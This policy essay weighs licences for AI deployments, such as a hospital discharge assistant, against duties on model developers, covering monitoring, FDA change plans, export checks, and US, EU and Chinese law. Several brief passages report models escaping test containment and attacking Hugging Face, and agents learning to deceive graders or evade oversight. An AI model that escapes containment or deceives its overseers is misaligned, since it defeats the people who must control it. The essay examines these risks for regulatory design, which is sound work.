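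The developer would be the applicant, the operator and the supplier of the model. In a hospital, doctors and patients may complain when something goes wrong, but much of what happens inside an AI company is invisible to outsiders. Unless an outsider can read the logs and report freely, the regulator would be approving descriptions it could not check. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, so such access is at least practicable.

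### Before there is a finished model to declare

An internal-use licence works best once a model exists and testers have examined it. A developer about to begin a training run cannot fill in the entry on capabilities, because it does not know what the model will be able to do.

Reinforcement learning with tools is close enough to deployment that a regulator could license it in much the same way, but the evidence would have to come almost entirely from the environment the model runs in. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have completed their safety training, so nobody should count on them to refuse. OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own containment, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that should have been separate. OpenAI has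 strengthened the containment, but next year's model may find other ways through it, so a regulator would have to ask for the test to be repeated whenever the models improved.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further than most developers' rules. It calls for structured safety documents before a company continues any leading reinforcement learning run, though it treats full safety cases as an aspiration. If a regulator reviewed those documents at intervals during a run, it could stop a model that was becoming too dangerous for its containment. But this would in effect license training, even if it were called a deployment licence.

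Pretraining fits the form even less well, because the model predicts text and has no tools, users or purpose to declare. The main risks are that someone steals the weights and that the finished model turns out to be more capable, or less well aligned, than its developer can manage. Anthropic's delay was meant to address both risks, and it came before there was a model to license.

Requiring evidence before a model is licensed for deployment can create danger during testing. A regulator needs tests with reduced safeguards to learn the worst a model can do, like the tests in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. A government could license the test sites, as it licenses laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and require proof of isolation before each test. The same rule could cover outside evaluators such as Irregular, whose configuration error was unrelated to the developer's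 own controls.

Even good containment limits only what a model can reach during training, not what it learns. If reinforcement learning rewards an agent for deceiving its graders, the agent may learn to deceive without internet access, and it will still have that tendency when staff start to use it.

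## Checking a deployment after it is licensed

A regulator has to keep checking a deployment after licensing it, because a model that learned to deceive in training may pass every test before approval, and honest users may find new uses for a system once they are familiar with it. The operator would log what the system does and report incidents. An auditor would read samples of the logs and visit some sites. The licence would expire after a fixed period unless the operator could show that the deployment had stayed within its bounds.

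### Who can see what

In the hypothetical hospital group example, the AI company hosts the model behind the discharge assistant and the hospitals run the service, so neither has complete information about the deployment.

| Party | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | Who logged in, which record was open, the draft, the doctor's corrections | Changes inside the model, failures at other customers |
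| AI company | The text of requests and answers, if its contract allows it to read them; the model version; patterns across customers | The rest of the patient's chart, what the doctor signed, any harm to the patient |
| Regulator | Whatever the other two hand over | Anything that neither of them recorded |

Two sets of logs make undeclared use harder to hide. If the hospitals reported 2,000,000 requests in a year and the AI company had billed them for 2,300,000, somebody would have to explain the other 300,000. The hospitals' log can also show how long each draft stayed open before the doctor signed it, which helps identify doctors who sign without reading, such as one who signs a three-page summary after four seconds.

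### Twenty thousand false alarms

Suppose that 2,000 of the assistant's 2,000,000 requests (0.1%), such as questions about treatment, fall outside the declared context. Software catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the requests that fall within the context. These figures are illustrative.

*true alarms = 2,000 × 0.95 = 1,900*

*false alarms = 1,998,000 × 0.01 = 19,980*

*share of flags that are real = 1,900 / 21,880 ≈ 9%*

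The detector is fairly accurate, but legitimate requests are so much more common that even a 1% error rate swamps the real breaches. The result depends heavily on two of the assumptions:

| Assumptions | True alarms | False alarms | Share real | Breaches missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,900 | 19,980 | 9% | 100 |
| Only 0.01% of requests are outside the context | 190 | 19,998 | 1% | 10 |
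| The detector wrongly flags only 0.1% | 1,900 | 1,998 | 49% | 100 |
| 10% of requests are outside the context | 190,000 | 18,000 | 91% | 10,000 |

Reviewing 21,880 flags at five minutes each would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly one full-time job. Six hospitals could afford that, but the reviewer would need clinical knowledge. They would also find about ten innocent requests for every real breach, so they may soon start to dismiss flags without reading them properly.

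The loss of privacy may be harder to accept. Each flagged request can contain part of a patient's record, so the reviewer could read extracts from nearly 20,000 wrongly flagged requests a year. With 400 doctors, that is about 50 false flags per doctor. The reviewer should work for the hospital group, which already holds the records, and the regulator should normally receive only totals and a few examples without names.

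To estimate how many breaches the software misses, an auditor would do better to plant known breaches than to sample unflagged requests. The 100 missed breaches would be spread among almost two million unflagged requests, so an auditor who read 1,000 of those would probably find none. If the software caught 190 out of 200 planted breaches, its true detection rate would probably lie between 91% and 97%, provided that the planted requests resembled real ones.

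A second AI system could screen the flags before a person sees them. In its August discussion paper, the FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring of medical devices, as Innolitics reports. Screening by a second system would save time and protect some patients' privacy, but a supervisor built on the same model as the assistant might miss the same problems the assistant misses.

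### Incident reports and slow decline

Incident reports can reveal harms that no detector was designed to catch, but only if somebody notices an incident. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) point out in *AEGIS* that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture a gradual decline in performance, because such a decline is not a reportable event. They cite a review of 943 adverse events across 823 AI devices, which found the reporting system insufficient for judging whether such devices are safe and effective. Similarly, a discharge assistant that gradually omitted more medicines might never produce a failure striking enough to report.

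According to Innolitics, the FDA paper discusses three kinds of monitoring that could catch such a decline. The maker could regularly retest the device against its original thresholds, independent clinicians could review a sample of real inputs and outputs, or software could check for drift, meaning a change in the data the device receives. Innolitics says the paper also considers accepting less study before sale in exchange for more of this monitoring.

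Drift monitoring doesn't require anyone to read individual records. Afdideh and colleagues tested a method that compares 34 measurements across batches of patients, using data from two hospitals. With at least 500 patients in a batch, it detected every switch from one hospital to the other and raised no false alarms on batches from the same hospital. However, the method only detects changes in the patients. It would miss a change in the right answer for the same patients, such as one caused by a new guideline. It also used numerical measurements, while a discharge assistant reads mostly text.

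### When the developer updates the model

When an AI company replaces a model, it can change the assistants used by a hospital, a pharmacy and a law firm on the same day, even though none of them altered anything. If 10,000 licensed deployments used one model and its developer replaced it every four months, requiring new approval for every changed deployment would lead to 30,000 reviews a year.

The FDA has not settled how to handle such updates. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options that range from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to FDA authorisation before the change. The agency also asked how manufacturers should detect changes to another company's model.

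For AI devices in general, the FDA already has a way to approve changes in advance, called a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing the changes, with pass marks set in advance
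- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer may then make the changes listed in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. It must compare the changed device with both the original and the latest version, and it may not introduce a change that fails. A manufacturer that departs from the plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA may seize the device.

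This works well for a device with one purpose. The maker of Fibresolve, a diagnostic tool for lung disease, updated it under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (how well it detects the disease) and specificity (how well it rules the disease out).

A general-purpose model fits the plan less well. The FDA recommends that the plan contain a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test, all within the device's intended use. Replacing the model with the AI company's next release would be a single change, but not a specific one. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* interprets the guidance as giving no blanket permission for "unrestricted model replacement".

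Much of the method could still work for a narrow deployment. The hospital group could commit to using a new model only if its drafts matched the charts of 2,000 past admissions at least 99% of the time and testers again failed to open a second patient's record. The second test is necessary because a more capable model may be better at getting around its limits. If each draft took ten minutes to check, three updates a year would require about 1,000 hours of checking. No comparable test exists for a "general assistant", since nobody could list all the tasks on which the new model has to match the old one.

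The plan also assumes that the manufacturer can decline a change, but a hospital that rents its model may not be able to. A licence would therefore have to require a contract under which the model's provider gives notice of changes and keeps both versions running long enough for the hospital to finish its tests, perhaps three months.

The EU AI Act has a similar but less detailed exception. A provider can avoid a new assessment for changes it defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how precisely the provider must define them.

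### End-use checks on exports

Export control shows how much of this checking a government manages in practice. When an American company exports sensitive goods, officials may visit the foreign buyer to confirm that the goods are where they should be and that the buyer is using them as declared. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, the bureau completed 1,840 of these end-use checks in fiscal year 2025, only 54 before shipment. It processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025.

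The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) found that the checks covered less than 1% of exported items each year. It examined 676 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 that concerned possible diversion to Russia or Belarus. The bureau rated 544 favourable and 38 unfavourable. Officials could not complete the other 94, for example because they could not find the business.

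The follow-up was also poor. Officials should have put everyone in those 94 cases on a watch list within days, but they left out 15 people and took almost two years to add another. They opened no investigative lead for 7 of the 38 unfavourable checks. The auditors reviewed 157 checks and found that 111 lacked supporting records in the bureau's main system.

A separate State Department programme checks arms exports. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* reports that 27% of the more than 350 cases closed in fiscal year 2025 were unfavourable, most often because somebody refused to cooperate. Neither programme's figures show how common violations are overall, because officials choose suspicious cases to check. Findings can also lead to no action. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), by Congress's audit office, GAO, reports that the Defense Department was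 tracking more than 150 incidents in which foreign governments might have broken the terms of arms transfers. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019, and GAO found that the department could not show it had assessed most of the known incidents.

Checking a hosted AI service should be easier than checking a crate of electronics. The regulator can get the logs without travelling, and a hospital that refuses to provide them can lose its licence. But someone still has to act on what the logs show. An expiry date helps because the permission then ends if an overworked regulator does nothing. The regulator should also choose some inspections at random, since only a random sample can show how many operators comply.

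The regulator must also be able to withdraw a licence in practice. If the six hospitals no longer had enough staff time to write discharge summaries by hand, the regulator would hesitate to switch off the assistant even after a serious failure. The hospitals should therefore rehearse working without it. For smaller failures, the regulator could suspend one of the assistant's permissions or its use in one ward.

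### Off-label use by doctors

Medicine offers better evidence of how often people depart from an approved use. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (2016) followed 46,021 adults in Quebec who received 151,305 new prescriptions. Of those prescriptions, 11.8% were off-label, and 80.9% of the off-label uses lacked strong scientific evidence, according to MDedge's *Off-label prescriptions frequently cause adverse events*. *Influence of data disclosures on physician decisions about off-label uses* reports a higher estimate, about 21%, for office-based doctors in the United States.

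| Use of the drug | Adverse events per 10,000 person-months | Risk compared with approved use, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 12.5 | – |
| Off-label, all | 19.7 | 44% higher |
| Off-label without strong evidence | 21.7 | 54% higher |
| Off-label with strong evidence | Not given | No significant difference |

The study is observational, so sicker patients may account for some of the difference. Still, the pattern suggests that a regulator should worry more about untested departures from the declaration than about departures in general. If doctors often asked for summaries in Polish, for example, the hospital could test the translations and ask for an amendment.

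Doctors may lawfully prescribe off-label, whereas an undeclared use of the assistant would breach its licence, so breaches should be rarer than off-label prescriptions. But if even 10% of requests were out of context, 91% of the 208,000 flags would be real breaches (last row of the detection table). That many breaches would probably mean that the declaration did not fit the doctors' work, and the regulator should either amend it or have the operator block the requests.

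The researchers could measure off-label use only because the Quebec system made doctors record the reason for every new prescription. A licence could similarly require users to choose a purpose from a short list before each session. Some would choose carelessly, but the regulator would have a stated purpose to compare with the logs.

### Use clauses in private licences

Developers already publish the weights of many models under licences that limit how they can be used, for example by forbidding harassment or the creation of malware. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Almost 650,000 had a licence of some kind, and about 12% of those licences included limits of this kind on behaviour.

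McDuff and colleagues found tools for tracking whether users obey licence clauses "severely lacking". Existing scanners can detect that a program contains licensed code, but are less able to show how someone uses it. They suggest marking models or their outputs so developers can trace them, and collecting complaints from the public. McDuff and colleagues helped create a tool for writing such licences, so they have no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard the licences are to enforce.

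The finding applies mainly to models that people run themselves. A developer that hosts a model can see the requests, but once it has published the weights, it can't see how other people use them unless somebody complains. If the hospital group ran an open-weight model on its own machines, the regulator could no longer check the hospital's log against the AI company's bill. It would need another independent count, perhaps from software that the hospital's staff could not alter.

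### How many reviewers?

The export bureau provides a very rough basis for estimating a regulator's workload. It had 585 funded positions in fiscal year 2024, according to GAO, so its 30,500 applications in 2025 come to about 52 per position. Licensing staff handle more than that on average, because many of the bureau's employees investigate violations or do other work. But reviewing evidence about an AI system could take much longer than reviewing an export.

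At that rate, 100,000 deployments would need about 1,900 staff for one review each. If three model updates a year each triggered another review, the number would rise to about 7,700. Operators would also have to prepare all those applications. A regulator could reduce the load in three ways:

- **Exemption:** the operator needs no permission. In 2026, the FDA exempted some wellness features and decision-support tools from its device rules, as MedTech Dive (2026) reported.
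- **Self-certification:** the operator declares that it meets published requirements, and the regulator audits some of the declarations.
- **Class licence:** the regulator approves a standard deployment once, with fixed tools and permissions, and any operator that matches it can register.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the 100,000 deployments divide as follows:

| Route | Deployments | Regulator's work each year | Full reviews |
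|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | 80,000 | None | 0 |
| Self-certification | 12,000 | Audit 2% | 240 |
| Class licence | 6,000 | Review 30 standard deployments and audit 5% of users | 330 |
| Individual licence | 2,000 | Review every one | 2,000 |

The 2,570 reviews would need about 50 staff, or about 165 if individually licensed deployments also needed a review after each of three updates. Nearly all the saving comes from assuming that only 2% of deployments need individual review, and a cautious regulator might put that share much higher.

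The discharge assistant would suit a class licence, because many hospitals would want the same tool with the same read-only connection. The regulator could examine that design thoroughly, and each hospital would then need to show only that it had installed the tool correctly. However, a mistake in the standard design would affect every hospital that used it.

Self-certification is riskier, because a dishonest or careless operator can certify anything and a 2% audit rate leaves 98% of declarations unchecked. It makes the most sense where users would quickly notice a failure and could undo it. Exempt deployments can also change. A drafting tool that starts without access to patient records may gain it a year later, and the regulator would not know unless the operator had to register the new connection.

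## Combining duties on the model with licences for deployments

A regulator that exempts most deployments and reviews the rest may keep up with the work, but its reviews won't cover a model that a developer is still testing in private or a copy that someone has stolen. Only duties on the developer can cover those cases. Governments have started to impose such duties, usually alongside separate rules on how customers use AI. The laws differ in whether they cover internal use, and hardly any of them require a licence.

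### The EU's separate duties for uses and models

The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for high-risk uses and another for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan among the high-risk uses. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. For most of these uses, the provider checks its own compliance and registers the system in an EU database, and no authority has to approve it. Medical devices are an exception, because an outside body must often certify them before sale.

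The model duties apply whatever customers do with the model. Providers must generally document a general-purpose model for the companies that build on it. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

The start dates, from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, are now far apart:

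| Duties | Apply from |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

In 2026 the EU postponed the start of its rules on high-risk uses, partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. For now, the EU enforces its rules on models but not those on high-risk uses, the opposite of what supporters of use-based regulation would choose.

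The Act only partly covers internal use. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. One recital, which guides judges but does not bind them, also excludes some models that a company uses purely for internal processes, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer that kept its strongest model in-house could cite this recital to claim an exemption, and a regulator could cite it to apply the duties.

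### China's filing system

China comes closest to approving both models and applications. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Although the law calls this a filing, in practice the regulator can hold a service back until it is satisfied, so the filing works much like a licence.

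In China, a company that builds an application on a model already on file has an easier route. It registers with the regulator's local office and displays the model's name and filing number. Thousands of applications can therefore rely on one examination of the model. Other countries could copy this efficient arrangement without adopting the aims of the Chinese assessment, a large part of which concerns politically forbidden content.

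The measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states now regulate the developers of the most powerful models, but none requires a licence. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Those developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If they do this and file their reports, they can release a model without official approval.

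SB 53 covers internal use indirectly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so giving a model to the developer's own staff does not count. But the developer's published plan must explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", how it deals with a model that evades oversight, and how it secures unreleased weights. The developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that companies must say why they believe their precautions are adequate, but do not have to convince anybody first.

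The reporting duty is narrow. Theft of the weights or loss of control counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July, so the incident probably fell outside both of those definitions. A separate definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get past controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it.

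New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Legislators amended it in March 2026 to align it with California's law, as IAPP's *The New Frontier* describes. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares with the other two. Illinois and New York give developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, while California gives them 15 days. Illinois also requires quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, and from 2028 large developers there must pay an independent auditor to check each year whether they have complied. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. This improves on self-reporting, although the auditor checks compliance with a plan the developer wrote.

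AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, also supports this approach, but predicts that the state will need better information on serious incidents and a way to address AI that fully automates AI research.

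### Proposals in Washington

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. An auditor could examine a company's internal use of its models if the company allows it.

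Senators have discussed a much stronger proposal. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would oblige developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophe. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might also gain the power to ask for proof of reasonable precautions. The draft would have overridden state laws. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by late September.

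Other members of Congress have made three more detailed proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of them. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) covered its introduction in July, and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the licence in the July version was for the organisations that check developers. That version also counted theft of weights and loss of control as incidents even if no one was hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong,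 notes that this version would have overridden state law on three functions but left states free to regulate deployment. A state could therefore still have licensed the pharmacy's assistant.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would create a full model licence by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law.

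The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models against government standards before both internal and external deployment. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would take effect in July 2028.

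Anthropic has its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that evaluators would not need a licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

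| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Licence or approval | Developer's own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model duties in force, high-risk duties postponed | No general licence | Partly, and open to argument |
| China's filing rules | In force | Approval in practice, for public services | No |
| California SB 53 | In force | None | Yes, through plans and summaries |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | None | Yes, on similar lines |
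| Illinois SB 315 | In stages from January 2027 | None | Yes, with outside audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | None | Possibly, through auditors |
| Senate draft | Stalled in September | No licence, but power to block release | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | In the July version, for the outside checkers | July definition of risk includes it |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced | For releasing an advanced model | Approval comes only at release |
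| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Testing before deployment, and power to block | Yes, tests come first |
| Anthropic's draft | Under revision | None | Unclear |

No American proposal in the table would license a particular organisation's use of a model. Agencies such as the FDA would continue to license such uses where they already fall under those agencies' laws.

### A game between a developer and a specialist

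Governments could instead regulate only the organisations that deploy AI. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) gives an economic reason to think this could make products less safe.

Their model is a game between a developer, which builds a general-purpose model, and one or more specialists, which adapt it for a particular field. The pharmacy chain would be a specialist. The game runs in this order:

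1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, called a floor, for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The developer and the specialist agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer decides how much safety and performance to build in.
4. The specialist decides how much to add.
5. The finished product earns revenue, which they share.

Either of them can walk away, in which case both get nothing. In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters, and the payoffs are:

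*developer = δ · r · b − c₀ · a²*

*specialist = (1 − δ) · r · b − c₁ · (b − a)²*

Here *a* is the safety that the developer builds in and *b* is the safety of the finished product. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue *r*, and the developer gets a share *δ* of it. The cost coefficients *c₀* and *c₁* multiply squared terms, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

Without regulation, the developer invests in safety because a safer model leads to a safer product, which earns more revenue. A safety floor on the specialist weakens that incentive, because the specialist must reach the floor even if the developer does nothing. The developer can then save its money and still collect its share of the revenue. If the floor is lower than the level of safety the two would have reached without regulation, the product ends up less safe.

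Laufer and colleagues illustrate this with one developer and three specialists, in a version of the game that includes performance. A floor of 1.2 on the specialists alone lowers safety in two of the three fields and total safety across all three. When they add a floor of 0.8 on the developer, these declines disappear and the least safe product improves, without loss of performance.

This example applies the formulas above to one specialist and safety alone, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The numbers are invented: revenue is 4 per unit of safety, the two share it equally, and both costs are 1.

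| Floor | Developer builds in | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Specialist 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Specialist 2.3 | 0.16 | 2.14 | 2.3 | 4.58 | 0 |
| Developer 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
| Developer 1.2, specialist 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.16 | 3.39 |

A floor of less than 1.5 on the specialist changes nothing here, because the developer still earns more by investing. Between 1.5 and 2, the floor lowers safety. Between 2 and 8, it raises safety, but the developer contributes only just enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing, and the specialist earns nothing. Above 8, the product is unprofitable. With suitable floors on both companies, the product is safer than with no regulation and both are better off, because each would have liked the other to invest more and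 the law commits them both to doing so.

The game-theoretic model fits deployment licences only roughly. It assumes that customers pay for safety, which they may not do when the harm falls on other people. It also treats safety as one quantity, so a specialist can make up for anything the developer leaves out. In practice, a hospital can restrict a database connection, but it can't secure the AI company's servers or remove an ability from the weights. If a developer did less to make its model safe because its customers held licences, it would leave gaps that no customer could fill. The game also leaves out internal use, because the developer earns nothing unless a specialist deploys the product.

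Even so, the result is a good reason to be wary of a lenient licensing scheme for deployments without duties on the model, because a weak scheme might do harm.

### Duties on the developer first, then licences for high-stakes contexts

A combined law could put duties on the developer from the start of training, and require a deployment licence only where a failure could do severe damage. One version would look like this:

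| Stage | Who must act | Duty | If they fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a leading training run | Developer | Show that security and containment are good enough for the strongest model the run might produce | The regulator delays the run |
| Before staff use the model | Developer | Test for dangerous abilities and declare limits on internal use | Use stays within a small, closely monitored group |
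| Before release | Developer | Show how much expert effort the safeguards withstand; file evidence that customers can refer to | The regulator delays or restricts release |
| Before a high-stakes deployment | Operator | Declare the context and prove bounds on its own tools and data | No licence |
| Before any other deployment | Operator | Obey ordinary law; register any new connection to sensitive data or equipment | A fine |
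| Afterwards | Both | Report incidents to one office | Suspension of the part that failed |

The developer's duties would apply only above a threshold based on the model, the company's spending or both. They come first because they would apply to few companies and because the harms they address are the hardest to undo. They could take effect before anyone sets up a licensing system for hospitals and banks.

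The regulator could identify high-stakes contexts with the test that Stix and colleagues propose. The pharmacy's refill assistant, which has one read-only connection, would need no licence unless the chain let it change prescriptions. The hospital group's discharge assistant could use a class licence. An agent with administrator access to a power company's control systems would need an individual licence. A general assistant that only answers questions would need no licence, because its main danger is that it could help someone with weapons or cyberattacks, which the developer's tests and safeguards should address.

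The developer's file of evidence links the duties on the model to the licences for deployments. When the hospital group applies for a licence, it would cite that file for anything that is true of every copy of the model, such as how well it resists jailbreaks. The group itself would prove only what depends on its own database, logins and doctors.

A failure by the developer should not automatically suspend every licence. If someone stole the weights, the discharge assistant would be no more dangerous to patients than before, and switching it off would penalise six hospitals for a theft that happened elsewhere. If a tester published an easy universal jailbreak, the regulator would have good reason to suspend the deployments in which strangers can enter free text, but could leave the others running.

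### A limit on capability and a limit on access

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, offer a different combination. They separate the question of how capable a system may become from the question of who may have a given capability. A "Capability Boundary" marks what nobody should build or deploy. Below it, an "Accessibility Boundary" sorts systems into three tiers:

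| Tier | Purpose | Who gets access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learning | Anyone, even anonymously | May be public |
| 2 | Research and development | Registered users, with stricter terms as capability rises | Public or restricted |
| 3 | The most capable systems and the most serious work | Vetted organisations, with full logging | Never public |

An independent body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in and its declared use. The highest rating decides:

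*tier = max(capability, autonomy, field, declared use)*

The autonomy scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources or alter its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 make a Tier 3 classification more likely, even for a system whose abilities alone would put it in Tier 2.

A declared purpose can raise a model's tier but never lower it, so a company cannot get a powerful model into Tier 1 by falsely calling it a teaching aid. The declaration matters more under deployment licences, so they need evidence that the declared limits hold.

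But the same rule gives an operator little credit for limiting what a system can do. If the hospital group built its discharge assistant on a leading model, the model's capability would seem to put the assistant in Tier 3, even though it can open only one record and write only one draft. Toh and Jain use "AI system" for both models and the agents built on them, so it is unclear whether an assessor should rate the model or the finished assistant. The tiers can also restrict a model because of a single use. A small model with public weights that controls pumps at a waterworks would belong in Tier 3 because of its field, and Tier 3 weights may not be public. The waterworks deserves close scrutiny, but nobody gains from trying to withdraw a harmless model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

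The combined law would handle both cases better, because it would require one assessment of the model and a separate assessment of the deployment. The tiers are weaker on internal use. They govern who outside the developer may have a capability, so the scheme covers a developer's own staff mainly through the Capability Boundary, which applies only to systems that should not exist.

### Constitutional limits on approval

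American courts are suspicious of any prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. How much this matters depends on what the developer needs permission to do.

Publishing weights is the activity that most resembles speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel struck down licensing rules for the export of encryption source code, in part because they gave officials too much discretion. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules, so the court never settled the question. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. A government that wanted to license the publication of dangerous weights would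 rely on *Corley*. The comparison seems fair, since people download weights to run them.

If a court did treat publication as speech, procedure would become very important. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Supreme Court held that the censor must go to court and carry the burden of proof, and that the court must decide promptly. The Senate draft reverses this, because the government would block the model and leave the company to sue. Anthropic's draft is closer to *Freedman*, since the government would have to make its case to a judge. But its standard is imminent catastrophic risk, which officials could seldom prove before the harm was under way. A law could keep the procedure and choose a less demanding standard.

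Most of the combined law has less to do with speech. An AI company is not addressing an audience when it has an agent rewrite training code, and a duty to guard a file does not restrict anyone's expression. A licence for a discharge assistant looks much like the approval that medical devices already need. Limiting licences to high-stakes contexts would also exclude most chatbots that discuss politics, where a legal challenge is more likely to succeed.

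Two other provisions could end up in court. The first is the requirement, in laws like SB 53, that companies publish statements about risk. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. Descriptions of security and testing are less controversial, so they should be easier to defend. The second is the SAFE AI Act's use of embedded evaluators, whose access may count as a search. The government normally needs consent or a warrant to inspect a business, except in closely regulated industries. The Supreme Court counted only four of these in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015): alcohol, firearms, mining and vehicle scrapyards. Congress could provide for warrants, or make access a condition of a licence and hope that the courts accept it.

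### Two sets of rules for one product

Companies will object that they would have to satisfy two regulators for one product. Europe's experience gives this objection some support. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the EU demands too much of high-risk systems, and that its 2026 reform was largely cosmetic because it postponed duties without fixing the problem.

The burden would be double only if both regulators asked for the same evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2,000 high-stakes deployments run on ten models, and that examining one model's security and dangerous abilities takes 3,000 hours. If every operator's application had to cover those subjects from scratch, the total would be 6,000,000 hours. With one examination for each model, it would be 30,000 hours, or about 17 full-time jobs. The ratio between the two totals depends only on how many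 deployments share a model. An operator should therefore have less to prove in a combined system than under deployment licences alone, where its application would have to cover a model that the operator did not build and can't inspect.

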